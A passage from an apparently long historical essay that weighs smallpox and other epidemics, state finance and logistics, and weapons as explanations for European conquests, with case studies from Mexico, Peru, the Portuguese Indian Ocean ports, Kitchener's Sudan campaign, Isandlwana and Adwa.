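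Still, nobody counted the dead, and many of the accounts are late. Sahagún's Nahua informants described the epidemic around 1555, after living through a worse one in 1545, and may have mixed up the two. Cortés wrote only half a page about smallpox in about 250 pages of letters to the king. McCaa plausibly argues that Cortés was defending his own conduct and mentioned the disease only to justify appointing local rulers. The early and independent sources make McCaa's position stronger than Brooks's, but they are much stronger evidence that the epidemic was very deadly than they are for any particular death rate.

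Smallpox was much milder in Spain, where most people caught it as children. A chronicler in Seville recorded that many children died of it in 1420. In Mexico, nobody had been exposed to the disease before, so adults and children fell ill together in what historians call a virgin-soil epidemic. McCaa reasons that if children were a third of the population, an outbreak that infected everyone would kill at least three times as many people as one that infected only children.

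It would also leave nobody to look after the sick. Sahagún's informants remembered people who could not move and starved because no one brought them food. An epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–1899 suggests how much nursing matters. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or 6 percent. In a settlement about half as large that refused it, 163 people died, or 74 percent. That difference is very large given that no doctor could cure the disease, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

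### Why it helped the Spaniards when their allies died too

The Tlaxcalans and other local allies also caught smallpox. If it killed the same proportion on both sides, it did little to change the balance between the Mexica and their Indigenous enemies. It also didn't make the Spaniards a much larger part of the army. If the epidemic killed 30 percent of the people from whom Cortés drew his 75,000 allies, he might have had about 107,000 without it, and his 900 Spaniards would have been 0.8 percent of the army instead of 1.2 percent. The advantage smallpox gave the Spaniards must have come mostly from who died and when.

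Almost all the Spaniards were immune to smallpox. One Spanish physician of the time found it remarkable that a man he knew had passed the age of twenty before catching it. Cortés and his captains could therefore plan for months ahead, while the Mexica lost two rulers within about half a year. According to McCaa, a new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns to secure their loyalty. Cuauhtémoc, Cuitlahuac's young successor, had no time to do this before Cortés returned and began winning those towns over one by one, often by negotiation.

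Sahagún wrote that the Mexica also lost many leaders and experienced soldiers, but Motolinía thought smallpox had mainly killed the poor and the young, and that the siege had killed the lords. Annals usually record the deaths of rulers and not those of ordinary people, so they probably make the damage to the leadership look worse than it was. But rulers' deaths mattered more politically. Smallpox killed several lords of Chalco, in the southeast of the valley, including one who had ruled for 33 years. Vacancies like these led to the requests for Cortés to confirm new rulers.

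The timing of Maxixcatl's death shows how much depended on luck. He was Cortés's main supporter in Tlaxcala, and when the Mexica tried to win Tlaxcala over in the summer of 1520, he persuaded his people to stay with Cortés. He caught smallpox only afterward. If the epidemic had killed him a few months earlier, Cortés might have lost the alliance that saved him.

Even after the epidemic, Tenochtitlan held out for more than two months. If Cuitlahuac had lived and more of its subject towns had stayed loyal, the city could probably have lasted longer and might have won. This supports Matthew Restall's view that the Spaniards needed smallpox as well as steel and local allies, but not Kupperman's stronger claim, because the Mexica had already been ill when the Spaniards and their allies attacked, and they still fought.

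### Whether an epidemic reached the Incas before Pizarro

In the usual account of Peru, smallpox spread south ahead of the Spaniards, killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac, and so caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats this early spread as well documented, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) finds the evidence for smallpox in Peru before 1558 thin and contradictory. It also notes that few chroniclers state clearly that smallpox killed Huayna Capac.

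Some early testimony supports the usual account. A Spanish inquiry of 1540–1541 attributed his death to smallpox, and the chronicler Pedro Cieza de León heard that more than 200,000 people had died, according to a Spanish text from the Interamerican Institute. But both recorded memories that were more than a decade old. In 1894 the Peruvian scholar Pablo Patrón proposed that the disease was bartonellosis, a bacterial infection native to the Andes, and the Interamerican Institute has since returned to that diagnosis in light of modern outbreaks.

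DNA has not settled the question. In July 2026 researchers published the first smallpox genomes from the Americas, which Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) describes as the strongest direct evidence that colonization brought the disease. The genomes came from two people buried in an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, a woman in her early thirties and a man of 18 to 20. According to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, the team tested bones from 13 people, but the other 11 may also have had smallpox that went undetected because of poor preservation. The burials date from between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so they could predate Pizarro's arrival or follow it by almost a century.

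Archaeologists also found bone damage typical of smallpox in two toddlers from an early colonial church cemetery at Huanchaco, on the Peruvian coast. Live Science's *Skeletons of Incan kids buried 500 years ago found marred with smallpox* reports that the disease probably reached that area with Pizarro's men. If that was the first outbreak there, smallpox cannot have weakened that part of Peru before they arrived.

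Which disease killed Huayna Capac matters less to the argument about technology than whether his death caused the civil war. His eldest son died of disease soon after him, leaving two other sons to fight over the throne, so an epidemic of any kind may well have helped Pizarro. If the disease was native to the Americas, however, the Spaniards were simply lucky in their timing. Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco also showed that disease had not left the Incas short of soldiers.

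### The epidemics of 1545 and 1576

The worst losses in Mexico came a generation after the conquest. Two epidemics of a disease that Nahuatl speakers called *cocoliztli*, meaning "pest", broke out in 1545 and 1576. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, give these estimates:

| Epidemic | Estimated deaths | Share of Indigenous population |
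| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox, 1519–1520 | 5–8 million | Not given |
| Cocoliztli, 1545–1548 | 5–15 million | Up to 80 percent |
| Cocoliztli, 1576–1578 | 2–2.5 million | About 50 percent of those left |

The estimated death tolls depend on Mexico's population in 1519, for which published figures range from 4.5 million to 30 million. If the lowest figure is right, smallpox cannot have killed 5 million people there in 1520. A more recent review, *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025), gives 5 to 10 million deaths for the two cocoliztli epidemics together.

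Historians agree more about proportions. McCaa finds that most estimates imply that the population fell by more than half over the century, and probably by more than three-quarters. Only one of the main scholars he compares, Ángel Rosenblat, puts the fall below a quarter. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 75 to 95 percent for the Americas as a whole.

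A rough calculation shows that most of the deaths came in 1545 or later. Ignoring births and other deaths, if smallpox killed 30 of every 100 people alive in 1519, an epidemic that killed 80 percent of the survivors in 1545 would have killed another 56, and one that killed half of the rest in 1576 would have killed 7 more. Even if the 1545 epidemic killed only half the survivors, it would have killed 35, still more than smallpox did in 1520. The later deaths cannot explain the fall of Tenochtitlan, though they must have made it much easier for Spain to keep control.

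The epidemics also struck Spain's allies. Texcoco sided with Cortés in 1521, but Juan Bautista Pomar, a historian from the city, wrote in the 1580s that it had once had 15,000 citizens and now had fewer than 600.

The cause of cocoliztli is still unknown. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think it was a native hemorrhagic fever, a viral disease that causes severe bleeding, carried by rodents, though nobody has identified the virus. Francisco Hernández, the chief physician of New Spain, described patients in 1576 who bled from the nose, eyes and mouth and often died within three or four days. The disease mostly spared the warm coastal lowlands, which would be odd for a new infection from overseas. Tree rings show that both epidemics occurred during the worst drought in six centuries, although the one in 1545 began in a brief wet spell. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suggest that drought crowded the rodents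 together and rain then let them multiply, as happened before a hantavirus outbreak in the southwestern United States in 1993.

A rival explanation is enteric fever, a group of bacterial infections that includes typhoid. In 2018 a team tested 29 skeletons from the only known cemetery of the 1545 epidemic, at Teposcolula-Yucundaa in southern Mexico. Ten contained *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, which causes enteric fever, according to the Max Planck Society's *Possible cause of early colonial-era Mexican epidemic identified*. However, the test could not detect viruses that use RNA instead of DNA, according to Archaeology's *Conquistador Contagion*. The suspected hemorrhagic fever would have been caused by such a virus, so the team could not rule it out.

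Later finds have strengthened the case that the bacterium came from Europe but made it less clear that it caused the epidemic of 1545. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports the same lineage in Spain. Guevara Flores, Bravo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient genomic insights into Salmonella enterica Paratyphi C from Central Mexico*, found it in a young woman buried in Mexico City in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. They estimate that her strain separated from the one in southern Mexico around the start of the colonial period, which fits a European introduction. But if people carried the bacterium for centuries outside the great epidemics, finding it in ten victims of 1545 does not prove that it killed them. Blevins and colleagues still regard the evidence as inconclusive.

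### The virgin-soil hypothesis and its critics

The historian Alfred Crosby made the idea of virgin-soil epidemics famous in 1976, arguing that people who had never encountered a disease were almost defenseless against it. Jones complains that later writers reduced this to the claim that Indigenous Americans had "no immunity", which could mean that they lacked genes for resistance, had not caught the diseases as children, or were weakened by hunger and exhaustion. Crosby himself had stressed malnutrition and social chaos.

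The evidence for a genetic weakness is poor. McCaa favors the theory that Indigenous Americans were genetically similar to one another, so a virus that had adapted to one person was already well suited to the next. But Collen and colleagues note that measles and smallpox kept killing many Europeans after many centuries of exposure, so Europeans had not simply evolved resistance. The lack of childhood infections is much better established, and it explains why so many adults died in 1520. It would not explain the later epidemics if cocoliztli was native to Mexico.

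Jones thinks colonial conditions probably mattered a great deal, although nobody can separate their effect from that of prior exposure. Under the *encomienda* system, the Crown gave individual Spaniards the right to demand labor and tribute from Indigenous communities. Acuna-Soto and colleagues describe workers in fields and mines who were badly fed, overworked and treated almost as slaves. The Conversation's *Have scientists really found the germ responsible for killing 15m Aztecs?* adds that officials moved people into crowded settlements, where infections spread more easily. Francisco Ceynos, a judge in Mexico City for more than thirty years, wrote in 1565 that taxes and mistreatment had reduced the population as much as illness had.

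The archaeologist Alan Covey told CIDRAP that Peru's population also fell by about half in the thirty years before the censuses of the 1570s, and he attributes some of the decline to forced labor, hunger and violence. If he and Ceynos are right, the deaths of the later sixteenth century were partly a result of Spanish control, so they cannot explain how the Spanish first gained it.

### Malaria and quinine in Africa

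In tropical Africa, disease protected the defenders. *Imperialism and War Technology* reports that malaria and other tropical diseases killed more than half of the Europeans on some early nineteenth-century expeditions into the interior. Steamboats could carry Europeans upriver, but many would still die there. African adults had usually survived malaria as children and had some protection, just as Spanish adults had against smallpox.

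Quinine, a drug from the bark of an Andean tree, reduced the danger from malaria. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger lost more than 40 of about 150 Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the river, gave the crew quinine every day as a preventive, and lost nobody. But he had only about a dozen Europeans with him, too few to show what death rate an army would have had. Doctors learned to use quinine well before researchers established, at the end of the century, that mosquitoes spread malaria.

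Quinine fits Daniel Headrick's argument that new tools made conquest cheap. It let more Europeans live long enough to fight and then govern, though it gave them no advantage in battle. It was not enough by itself, since about thirty years passed between Baikie's voyage and the scramble for Africa. It also did not protect against yellow fever or dysentery, which gave European governments another reason to rely on African soldiers.

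Smallpox was not part of the technology gap, because the Spaniards did not make it, control it or understand it. But even if the victory of 1521 depended on smallpox, steel and ships could have been necessary too. Comparing the Americas with tropical Africa better shows how much disease mattered. Between 1500 and 1800 Europeans took ships, swords and guns to both. They conquered large parts of the Americas, but in tropical Africa they held little beyond coastal forts and a few footholds such as Portuguese Angola. At the Cape, in the far south, where malaria was not a problem, settlers moved inland. However, the technology gap was also smaller in tropical Africa than in Mexico, since many African armies had iron weapons and some had cavalry and guns.

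## The view that states, money and transport decided

Historians who stress state capacity think the ability to supply large armies far from their bases did more for European conquest than any particular weapon. They disagree about how early Europeans had this ability. Cortés and his backers paid for much of the expedition to Mexico themselves, and the Spanish Crown did little for him until he had nearly won. By 1898 the British and Egyptian governments could feed 25,000 soldiers in a desert a thousand miles from their base.

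### The military revolution

The historian Michael Roberts proposed the military revolution thesis in 1955, and Geoffrey Parker extended it to overseas conquest in 1988. The thesis starts with heavy bronze cannon, which after about 1430 could knock down the high walls of traditional fortresses, according to *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008). About a century later, engineers responded with geometric fortresses whose low, thick walls could withstand bombardment. Attackers now usually had to surround a fortress and starve it out, which took a large army and many months. Rulers therefore needed more soldiers, more taxes to pay them, and more officials to collect the taxes and organize supplies. Europeans also learned to put heavy guns on sailing ships and, in the 1590s, to train infantry to fire in volleys, one rank shooting while the others reloaded.

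Even Parker, writing with Sanjay Subrahmanyam, accepts that the Spaniards did not particularly need all of this in Mexico and Peru, where their opponents had neither efficient cannon nor steel. The Europeans' opponents in Asia had both. Gunpowder came from China, and people in western India were using firearms by the 1490s, before the first Portuguese ships arrived. Subrahmanyam and Parker think only the artillery fortress was useful everywhere, because it let Europeans hold what they had taken. They date European success against the most advanced Asian states to after 1650, when competition among Europeans had led to further improvements.

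Asian rulers also knew that money could matter more than guns. In 1526 Babur, the founder of the Mughal Empire, defeated the sultan of Delhi at Panipat with cavalry, archers, matchlock guns and cannon. The sultan was far richer and could have hired a much larger army, but he did not spend the money. In his memoirs, Babur thanked God that his opponent was "able neither to satisfy warriors nor to part with his treasury".

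### Hoffman's tournament

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Philip Hoffman argues that Europeans improved gunpowder weapons so much because competition in western Europe took the form of a winner-take-all tournament, which led rulers to spend enormous sums on war. The Chinese had invented these weapons, and several Asian states used them expertly. The usual explanation for Europe's greater progress is competition, but states elsewhere also fought one another.

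A simple contest shows why such spending depends on the rivals being similar. Two rulers want a prize worth P. Each must pay a fixed cost b to have an army at all, and then decides how much force to buy. Ruler 1 buys x units at a price of c each, and Ruler 2 buys y units at a price of d. The chance that Ruler 1 wins is x/(x + y). If each ruler chooses the best reply to the other, their expected gains, before subtracting b, are:

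Ruler 1: P × (d / (c + d))²

Ruler 2: P × (c / (c + d))²

If both rulers can raise soldiers at the same cost, so that c = d, each expects to gain P/4 after spending P/4 on force. If force costs Ruler 2 three times as much, Ruler 2's expected gain falls to P/16. If the fixed cost is a tenth of the prize, the evenly matched rulers will fight, but the weaker ruler in the unequal pair will stay out, and the stronger one will have no reason to keep spending. A large empire surrounded by weaker neighbors is in the stronger ruler's position. Western Europe had several kings who could each hope to beat the others, so they kept fighting.

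Hoffman adds learning by doing, meaning that armies improve their weapons and methods by using them. The more rulers spend on gunpowder warfare, the faster it improves. Chinese emperors had less reason to spend on it because they often fought nomadic horsemen, against whom early guns were of limited use. Over a few centuries, small differences in the rate of improvement could add up to a large technology gap. Hoffman's explanation combines state capacity and technology, since taxes paid for the wars that made the weapons better.

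### Sharman's objection

J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, rejects this line of argument in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He thinks Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before about 1800. His article *Myths of military revolution* points out that European expeditions elsewhere lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. Kings fought in Europe with massed musketeers, pikemen and very large armies, but they or their trading companies usually sent only a few hundred men overseas. Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to skill in finding local allies and, above all, to deference to powerful states. Europeans asked permission to trade, paid for it, and avoided wars they would have lost.

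The sea was the main exception. Europeans gained supremacy there by default, because strong land powers were largely indifferent to it, according to the publisher's description that Boffins Books reprints. The Mughal and Ming emperors drew their wealth from farmland and could tolerate foreigners in a few ports. Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy* finds that non-Western states with equivalent technology almost never used large-scale naval force to help their merchants, while Europeans routinely did.

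It is unclear how equal Sharman thinks technology was at sea. According to the summary of a related article, *Power and Profit at Sea*, Europeans had both the "technical capacity" and the cultural inclination to control the oceans, and Eastern empires lacked them. If Asian rulers could have built equivalent fleets and chose not to, their priorities explain the result. But if they would have needed decades to catch up, Europeans had a technological advantage at sea, even though they had little or none on land.

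### Albuquerque's ports

The Portuguese conquests in the Indian Ocean are a good test because two of the usual explanations do not apply. People there had long been exposed to smallpox, and they had guns and steel. Portugal was also a small kingdom, with perhaps 1.5 million people at most. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed its possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, planned to seize and fortify a few ports that controlled the main sea routes. Hoffman notes that other Portuguese opposed his reliance on forts.

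| Port | Why it mattered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goa | Harbor on India's west coast | Taken, lost and retaken in 1510 |
| Malacca | Strait between the Indian Ocean and the China Sea | Taken in 1511 |
| Aden | Entrance to the Red Sea | Attack failed in 1513 |
| Hormuz | Entrance to the Persian Gulf | First attacked in 1507, secured in 1515 |

Albuquerque relied on good timing and local help to take Goa. He captured the city while its ruler was away, with the aid of Timoja, a well-known corsair. The ruler's army then drove him out, and his ships spent a miserable few months stuck in the river. A merchant who met him soon afterward found him "very displeased at the defeat", according to the account that Far Outliers reproduces. Albuquerque gathered more ships, including a squadron bound for Malacca, and retook the city within the year.

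After sacking Goa, Albuquerque told the king of Portugal that terror would bring other places to obedience "without the need to conquer them". The letter, quoted in The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019), is consistent with Sharman's view that the Portuguese were weak, since a commander with plenty of soldiers would have had less need to frighten people. But Albuquerque seems to have deferred only to rulers who could hurt him, and to have terrorized those who could not.

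Malacca is better evidence for Hoffman. The defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by nearly twenty to one and had war elephants, but the landing party turned the elephants back with pikes, the standard European infantry weapon. The Portuguese immediately built a fortress, which in 1568 withstood a siege by a seaborne Muslim force that outnumbered them and their allies ten to one. Hoffman considers such forts almost impregnable as long as ships could bring in food and men. The Portuguese state's main contribution was therefore to keep sending ships halfway around the world from Lisbon, year after year, which did not require governing much land.

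The evidence on Sharman's claim about indifference to the sea is mixed. No Mughal or Chinese emperor sent a great fleet to expel the Portuguese. But in 1510 Albuquerque feared that a fleet from the Red Sea would return and use Goa as a base against him. The Ottomans stopped the Portuguese at Jiddah in 1517 and kept enlarging their navy, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Portuguese disrupted trade through the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf but could not stop it. The smaller states they weakened fell mostly to larger Muslim neighbors.

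Guns, forts and regular shipping thus helped Portugal win several battles and gain lasting control of some harbors, but it never came close to conquering India. Sharman can fairly say that this is much less than people usually mean by European domination, though it is still a great deal for such a small kingdom.

### The reviews of *Empires of the Weak*

In a 2019 review of *Empires of the Weak*, Kinkel welcomes Sharman's suggestion that European dominance was a fairly brief phase, which makes the present shift of power toward China and India look like a return to normal. Other reviewers were less convinced. The political scientist William Zartman, writing in The Rest Journal, finds the attack on the military revolution thesis persuasive but complains that Sharman offers only a very broad idea of culture in its place. He also objects to Sharman's argument that Europeans lost their empires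 in the end, comparing it to calling the Roman Empire a failure because it eventually fell.

The harshest review, also titled *Empires of the Weak*, is by the German historian Jürgen Osterhammel (2020). He thinks Sharman is refuting a view that few scholars still hold, since hardly any specialist would deny that Europeans before 1800 adapted or submitted to local powers. He also thinks the small size of European forces in Mexico and India is less interesting than the stable colonial rule they eventually established. He is scornful of Sharman for treating the nineteenth century as a passing episode that deserves little attention.

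This last objection seems only partly right to me, because a theory about the years before 1800 does not have to explain what came later.

India is harder to explain by technology, because the British conquest began before the Industrial Revolution could have provided the weapons. State capacity is a plausible explanation. After the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the East India Company took over Bengal's taxes, and it could also borrow from wealthy Indian bankers. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other Indian power. It used this money, together with British control of the sea, against Mysore, a southern state that had modern weapons of its own and had tried to build a navy.

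### The Sudan campaign

Industrial states could move armies to places that earlier governments could hardly reach. Herbert Kitchener's army spent almost two and a half years getting to Omdurman, where the final battle, in September 1898, took one morning. Churchill, who took part in the last stage of the campaign, concluded that "The Khalifa was conquered on the railway."

Britain had already failed once, in 1885, when a force sent to relieve General Charles Gordon arrived two days after the Mahdists had taken Khartoum and killed him, according to Cartwright. The British also planned a 280-mile railway from the Red Sea to Berber, on the Nile, but gave up after 20 miles, according to Reginald Frontispiece Ltd's *A costly railway in Sudan and the fall of Gladstone's second government*.

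Kitchener began in 1896 with the northern province of Dongola. Boats were the cheapest transport, but rapids called cataracts blocked the Nile. At the Second Cataract, 2,000 men took an hour and a half to haul each steamer about a hundred yards through a narrow gap by cable. Weapons and Warfare describes how engineers brought a newer gunboat by rail in pieces and assembled it beside the river. In August, floods destroyed at least 12 miles of railway. Kitchener used a telephone line that still worked to gather 5,000 men at the breaks, and trains were running again in a week. By the end of the 1896 campaign, 43 of his men had died in the fighting and 256 from cholera and other causes.

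For the advance on Khartoum, he needed a railway to a point on the Nile above the worst cataracts. Berber was the obvious destination, but he could not take it without a large army, could not supply a large army without the railway, and could not safely build the railway until he had taken the town. So he chose Abu Hamed, a less important village that a small column with camels could capture. The line had to cross 230 miles of desert with no known water, and British railway experts told him that building it under war conditions was impossible.

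A young engineer, Lieutenant Édouard Girouard, ordered 15 new locomotives and 200 trucks from England. The main difficulty was water, because each train had to carry enough for its steam engine to go out and back. As the line grew longer, water took up more of each load, and Girouard's engineers expected it to fill a third of the trains' capacity by the end. They mounted a hundred 1,500-gallon tanks on trucks. They also found water at two places along the route, mostly by luck, since eight later wells were dry.

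| Date | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 1897 | Work begins at Wadi Halfa |
| 8 May 1897 | Main effort begins, with 40 miles of track laid |
| 20 July 1897 | Work stops at 130 miles because of the danger of attack |
| 7 August 1897 | A column marching along the Nile takes Abu Hamed |
| 1 November 1897 | Railway reaches Abu Hamed |
| 3 July 1898 | Railway reaches the Atbara River |
| Mid-August 1898 | Final advance begins |

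Supplying the army was a daily struggle until the railway was complete. In December 1897, a box of biscuits sent from Cairo to Berber traveled 1,141 miles in ten stages, three by rail, five by boat and two by camel. On another route, camels lost at least 30 percent of their loads. Once trains could reach the Atbara, they delivered three months' worth of stores in less than a week. According to the Egypt Study Circle's *The Reconquest of the Sudan*, Kitchener then waited for reinforcements and for the Nile to rise so that the gunboats could go on with the army.

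Churchill gives the cost in Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a British pound:

| Item | Cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railway | 1,181,372 | 50% |
| Military expenditure | 996,223 | 42% |
| Gunboats | 154,934 | 7% |
| Telegraph | 21,825 | 1% |
| Total | 2,354,354 | 100% |

Half the money went on the railway. The British government lent £800,000 and later turned the loan into a gift, which left Egypt to pay about two-thirds of the total. Churchill was delighted at how little this cost the British taxpayer, but he mentions only the soldiers' extra pay, so the total probably omits their ordinary wages and understates the true cost.

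The two sides also fed their armies differently. When the Egyptian harvest was poor, Kitchener's government bought 5,000 tons of grain from India and Russia. The Khalifa had to take supplies from his own subjects. In 1897 he decided to station an army of at least 10,000 at Metemma, the main town of the Jaalin people. The Jaalin expected the soldiers to plunder them, so they rebelled and asked Kitchener's side for help. The Khalifa's army stormed the town and massacred its defenders before a camel convoy with 1,100 rifles could arrive. The Khalifa had turned a people on his main line of defense against him, partly because he had no better way to supply his troops.

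Events after Omdurman are further evidence that transport mattered. The Khalifa retreated into country far from the river and the railway, and two expeditions sent after him turned back. He later marched back toward the Nile, and Kitchener's troops killed him in November 1899.

### Whether state capacity is a separate cause

All of this counts as technology under Hoffman's broad definition. Even a narrower definition would include locomotives, steamers and telegraphs. The Khalifa could not have obtained a railway by collecting more taxes, because he had no factories and no foreign supplier was likely to lay track for him. When a cylinder burst on Kitchener's best gunboat in 1896, the crew could get a replacement from Wadi Halfa. On this view, a technology gap takes effect through state capacity, because a government has to get the equipment that industry makes to where it can be used.

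The best argument on the other side is that armies with similar equipment got very different results. The British had trains, steamers and breech-loading rifles in 1885, but they reached Khartoum too late. In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army under Colonel William Hicks and captured hundreds of modern rifles and some field guns from the Egyptians. The Egyptian government could buy good weapons but could not field a good army. Fifteen years later, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers made up most of the force that won at Omdurman.

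These comparisons have weaknesses. The 1885 expedition was late largely because the prime minister, William Gladstone, had not wanted to send it, so the delay may show a lack of will more than a lack of ability. Weapons and training also improved between 1883 and 1898. But the comparisons suggest that differences in state capacity can change who wins even when technology stays roughly the same. That makes state capacity a separate cause from technology, although by the 1890s a government needed industrial equipment to exercise much of it at a distance.

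In Sudan, weapons probably decided the battle of Omdurman, but transport and money decided whether Kitchener could fight there with 25,000 men. Both were necessary to win the war, but weapons were easier for an opponent to acquire. The Mahdists captured rifles, cannon and steamers, and used them against Kitchener in 1896, though with poor ammunition. They had also captured a railway in the 1880s, but they tore up the rails and burned the sleepers.

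## What happened when defenders were well armed, changed tactics or rose again

Like the Mahdists, Ethiopia and the Boer republics acquired European weapons, importing modern rifles and artillery in bulk. The Ndebele, who had lost two battles to machine guns in 1893, rose again in 1896 and no longer charged the guns. These wars and the Zulu victory at Isandlwana are good tests of the rival explanations because in each the invader lacked or failed to use one of its usual advantages. African losses are estimates, since nobody made a full count.

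| Case | Invading or colonial force | Defenders or rebels | Losses of the invading or colonial side | Losses of the defenders or rebels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | About 1,800, with breech-loading rifles and two light guns | About 20,000, mostly with spears and old muskets | More than 1,300 killed | 1,000 to 2,000 killed |
| Adwa, 1896 | About 17,700, with 56 guns | About 100,000, mostly with rifles, and about 40 guns | About 6,000 killed, 1,400 wounded, 3,000 captured | 4,000 to 7,000 killed, 8,000 to 10,000 wounded |
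| Ndebele and Shona risings, 1896–1897 | A few thousand settlers and soldiers, with Maxims | At least 10,000 Ndebele, and many separate Shona groups | About a tenth of the settlers killed | Unknown, probably thousands |
| Boer War, 1899–1902 | About 450,000 over the whole war | About 87,000 over the whole war | About 22,000 soldiers dead, mostly from disease | About 7,000 fighters dead, and far more civilians |

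### Isandlwana, 1879

In January 1879 Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom from the British colony of Natal. On 22 January he took about half of his main column to look for the Zulu army and left the rest in a camp below the hill of Isandlwana, without trenches or a defensive ring of wagons. The Zulus attacked the front of the camp and came around both sides. The British infantry held up the Zulu center for a while with Martini-Henry rifles, but their line was too long and too far from the tents. Once the Zulus got around it, the fighting was hand to hand.

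That afternoon and night, 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus attacked the mission station at Rorke's Drift, a few miles away. About 150 men with the same rifles held it from behind a wall of grain sacks and biscuit boxes, and 17 of them died.

Lanchester's square law explains the first result but not the second. At Isandlwana, each man on the British side would have needed to be about 120 times as effective as each Zulu:

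(20,000 / 1,800)² ≈ 123

Kitchener's men managed only about 90 at Omdurman, with much better equipment. But by the same formula, the defenders of Rorke's Drift should have had no chance. A man with a spear counts as a shooter in the formula, but he could do little against men behind a wall. The technology gap was equally large in both fights, and the barricade let the British use it.

The victory at Isandlwana did not save the Zulu kingdom. Its soldiers were part-time and went home after the battle, and the army could not easily replace its dead. The Zulus captured about 1,000 Martini-Henrys and fired some of them in March at Khambula, where they lost heavily attacking another fortified camp. Britain meanwhile sent thousands of reinforcements by sea. On 4 July Chelmsford marched on the royal capital, Ulundi, with about 5,200 men in a hollow square, this time with 12 guns and two Gatlings.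 About a dozen of his men and more than 1,000 Zulus died. In August the British captured King Cetshwayo.

This war fits poorly with Paul MacDonald's theory of social ties. In January 1879 the British had few close ties inside the kingdom, and the king commanded a largely united army. Under the theory, conquest should be hardest in those conditions. It was harder than Chelmsford expected, but it still took less than six months. The king's half-brother Hamu defected to the British only in March, after the fighting had started, and weapons and reinforcements probably decided the war. Divisions mattered more afterward. British officials split the kingdom among thirteen chiefs, who were soon at war with one another, and this helped Britain take control when it annexed the country in 1887.

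### Adwa, 1896

Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery from French, Russian and Italian suppliers, among others. Italy had armed him in the 1880s, when it hoped to use him against the previous emperor. The two countries then fell out over an 1889 treaty that made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate in the Italian text but not in the Amharic one.

On the night of 29 February 1896, General Oreste Baratieri sent four brigades toward the Ethiopian camp near Adwa. More than a third of his men were African, mostly from the Italian colony of Eritrea. The brigades had poor maps and lost touch with one another in the mountains, and the next day the Ethiopians defeated them separately. In October Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence, though it kept Eritrea.

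MacDonald counts Adwa as evidence against the military superiority thesis. Peter Liberman, in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, instead calls it "an exception that proves the rule" because Menelik had rifles. MacDonald's published reply does not address this point. Carlson also considers the Ethiopians the one real exception among colonial opponents, who usually had obsolete weapons.

Liberman is right that Adwa does not refute the weapons view, provided the view is that a large technology gap leads to victory. The gap at Adwa was small, and the better-equipped invader lost. But Menelik also had an army drawn from nearly the whole country, which most African rulers lacked. Rulers from Tigray, Gojjam and other regions brought their own troops, and two Tigrayan lords allied with Italy changed sides a few weeks before the battle. MacDonald's theory explains this part of the victory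 better than Liberman's does.

The square law gives a rough idea of how much each advantage mattered. Counting captured men as losses, the Italian side lost about 10,500 of its 17,700 men, so 7,200 remained. If 14,000 of the 100,000 Ethiopians were killed or wounded, 86,000 remained:

(100,000² − 86,000²) / (17,700² − 7,200²) ≈ 2,604 million / 261 million ≈ 10

Each man on the Italian side was therefore about 10 times as effective as each Ethiopian, compared with 90 times for Kitchener's army against the Mahdists. Baratieri needed an advantage of about 32 to win. With one like Kitchener's, he would probably have won even against a united Ethiopia. With an advantage of 10, he would have beaten an army of fewer than about 56,000, so Menelik could also have lost if half the regional rulers had stayed at home. The calculation treats the battle as one large firefight, which it was not, and the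 Ethiopian losses are uncertain. Still, it suggests that Ethiopia needed both its rifles and its unity to win, and that Liberman and MacDonald each identified one of two decisive factors.

Samori Touré, who built an empire in West Africa, had many of the same weapons but still lost. Harvey describes how he bought firearms and set up workshops to repair them. He fought the French on and off from 1882 until they captured him in 1898. Modern rifles prolonged his war by years, but he faced a great revolt by his own subjects in 1888 and never had an army the size of Menelik's.

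In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia again, with several hundred thousand soldiers, tanks, aircraft and mustard gas. It took the capital in seven months. The technology gap was much wider than in 1896, so the result fits Liberman's reading, but Italy also sent many times more men, so weapons alone can't explain the result. Ethiopians kept fighting in the countryside after the capital fell, until British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941.

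### The Ndebele rising, 1896–1897

The British South Africa Company defeated the Ndebele in 1893 and controlled them for two and a half years. It took land and most of their cattle, and forced people to work. Then rinderpest, a cattle plague, killed many of the remaining cattle. At the end of 1895 the Company's administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, took most of the white police on a failed raid into the Transvaal, a neighboring Boer republic. In March 1896 the Ndebele rose and killed more than 100 settlers in about a week.

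The Ndebele had learned from the battles at Shangani and Bembesi. Thousands surrounded Bulawayo, but they did not rush the wagon laager in its center, where the settlers had machine guns. When relief columns arrived, the Ndebele withdrew to the Matobo Hills, a maze of granite boulders and caves south of the town. A Maxim was far less useful there, because the defenders could shoot from cover at short range and then disappear. The Company's troops attacked several times in July and August without clearing the hills.

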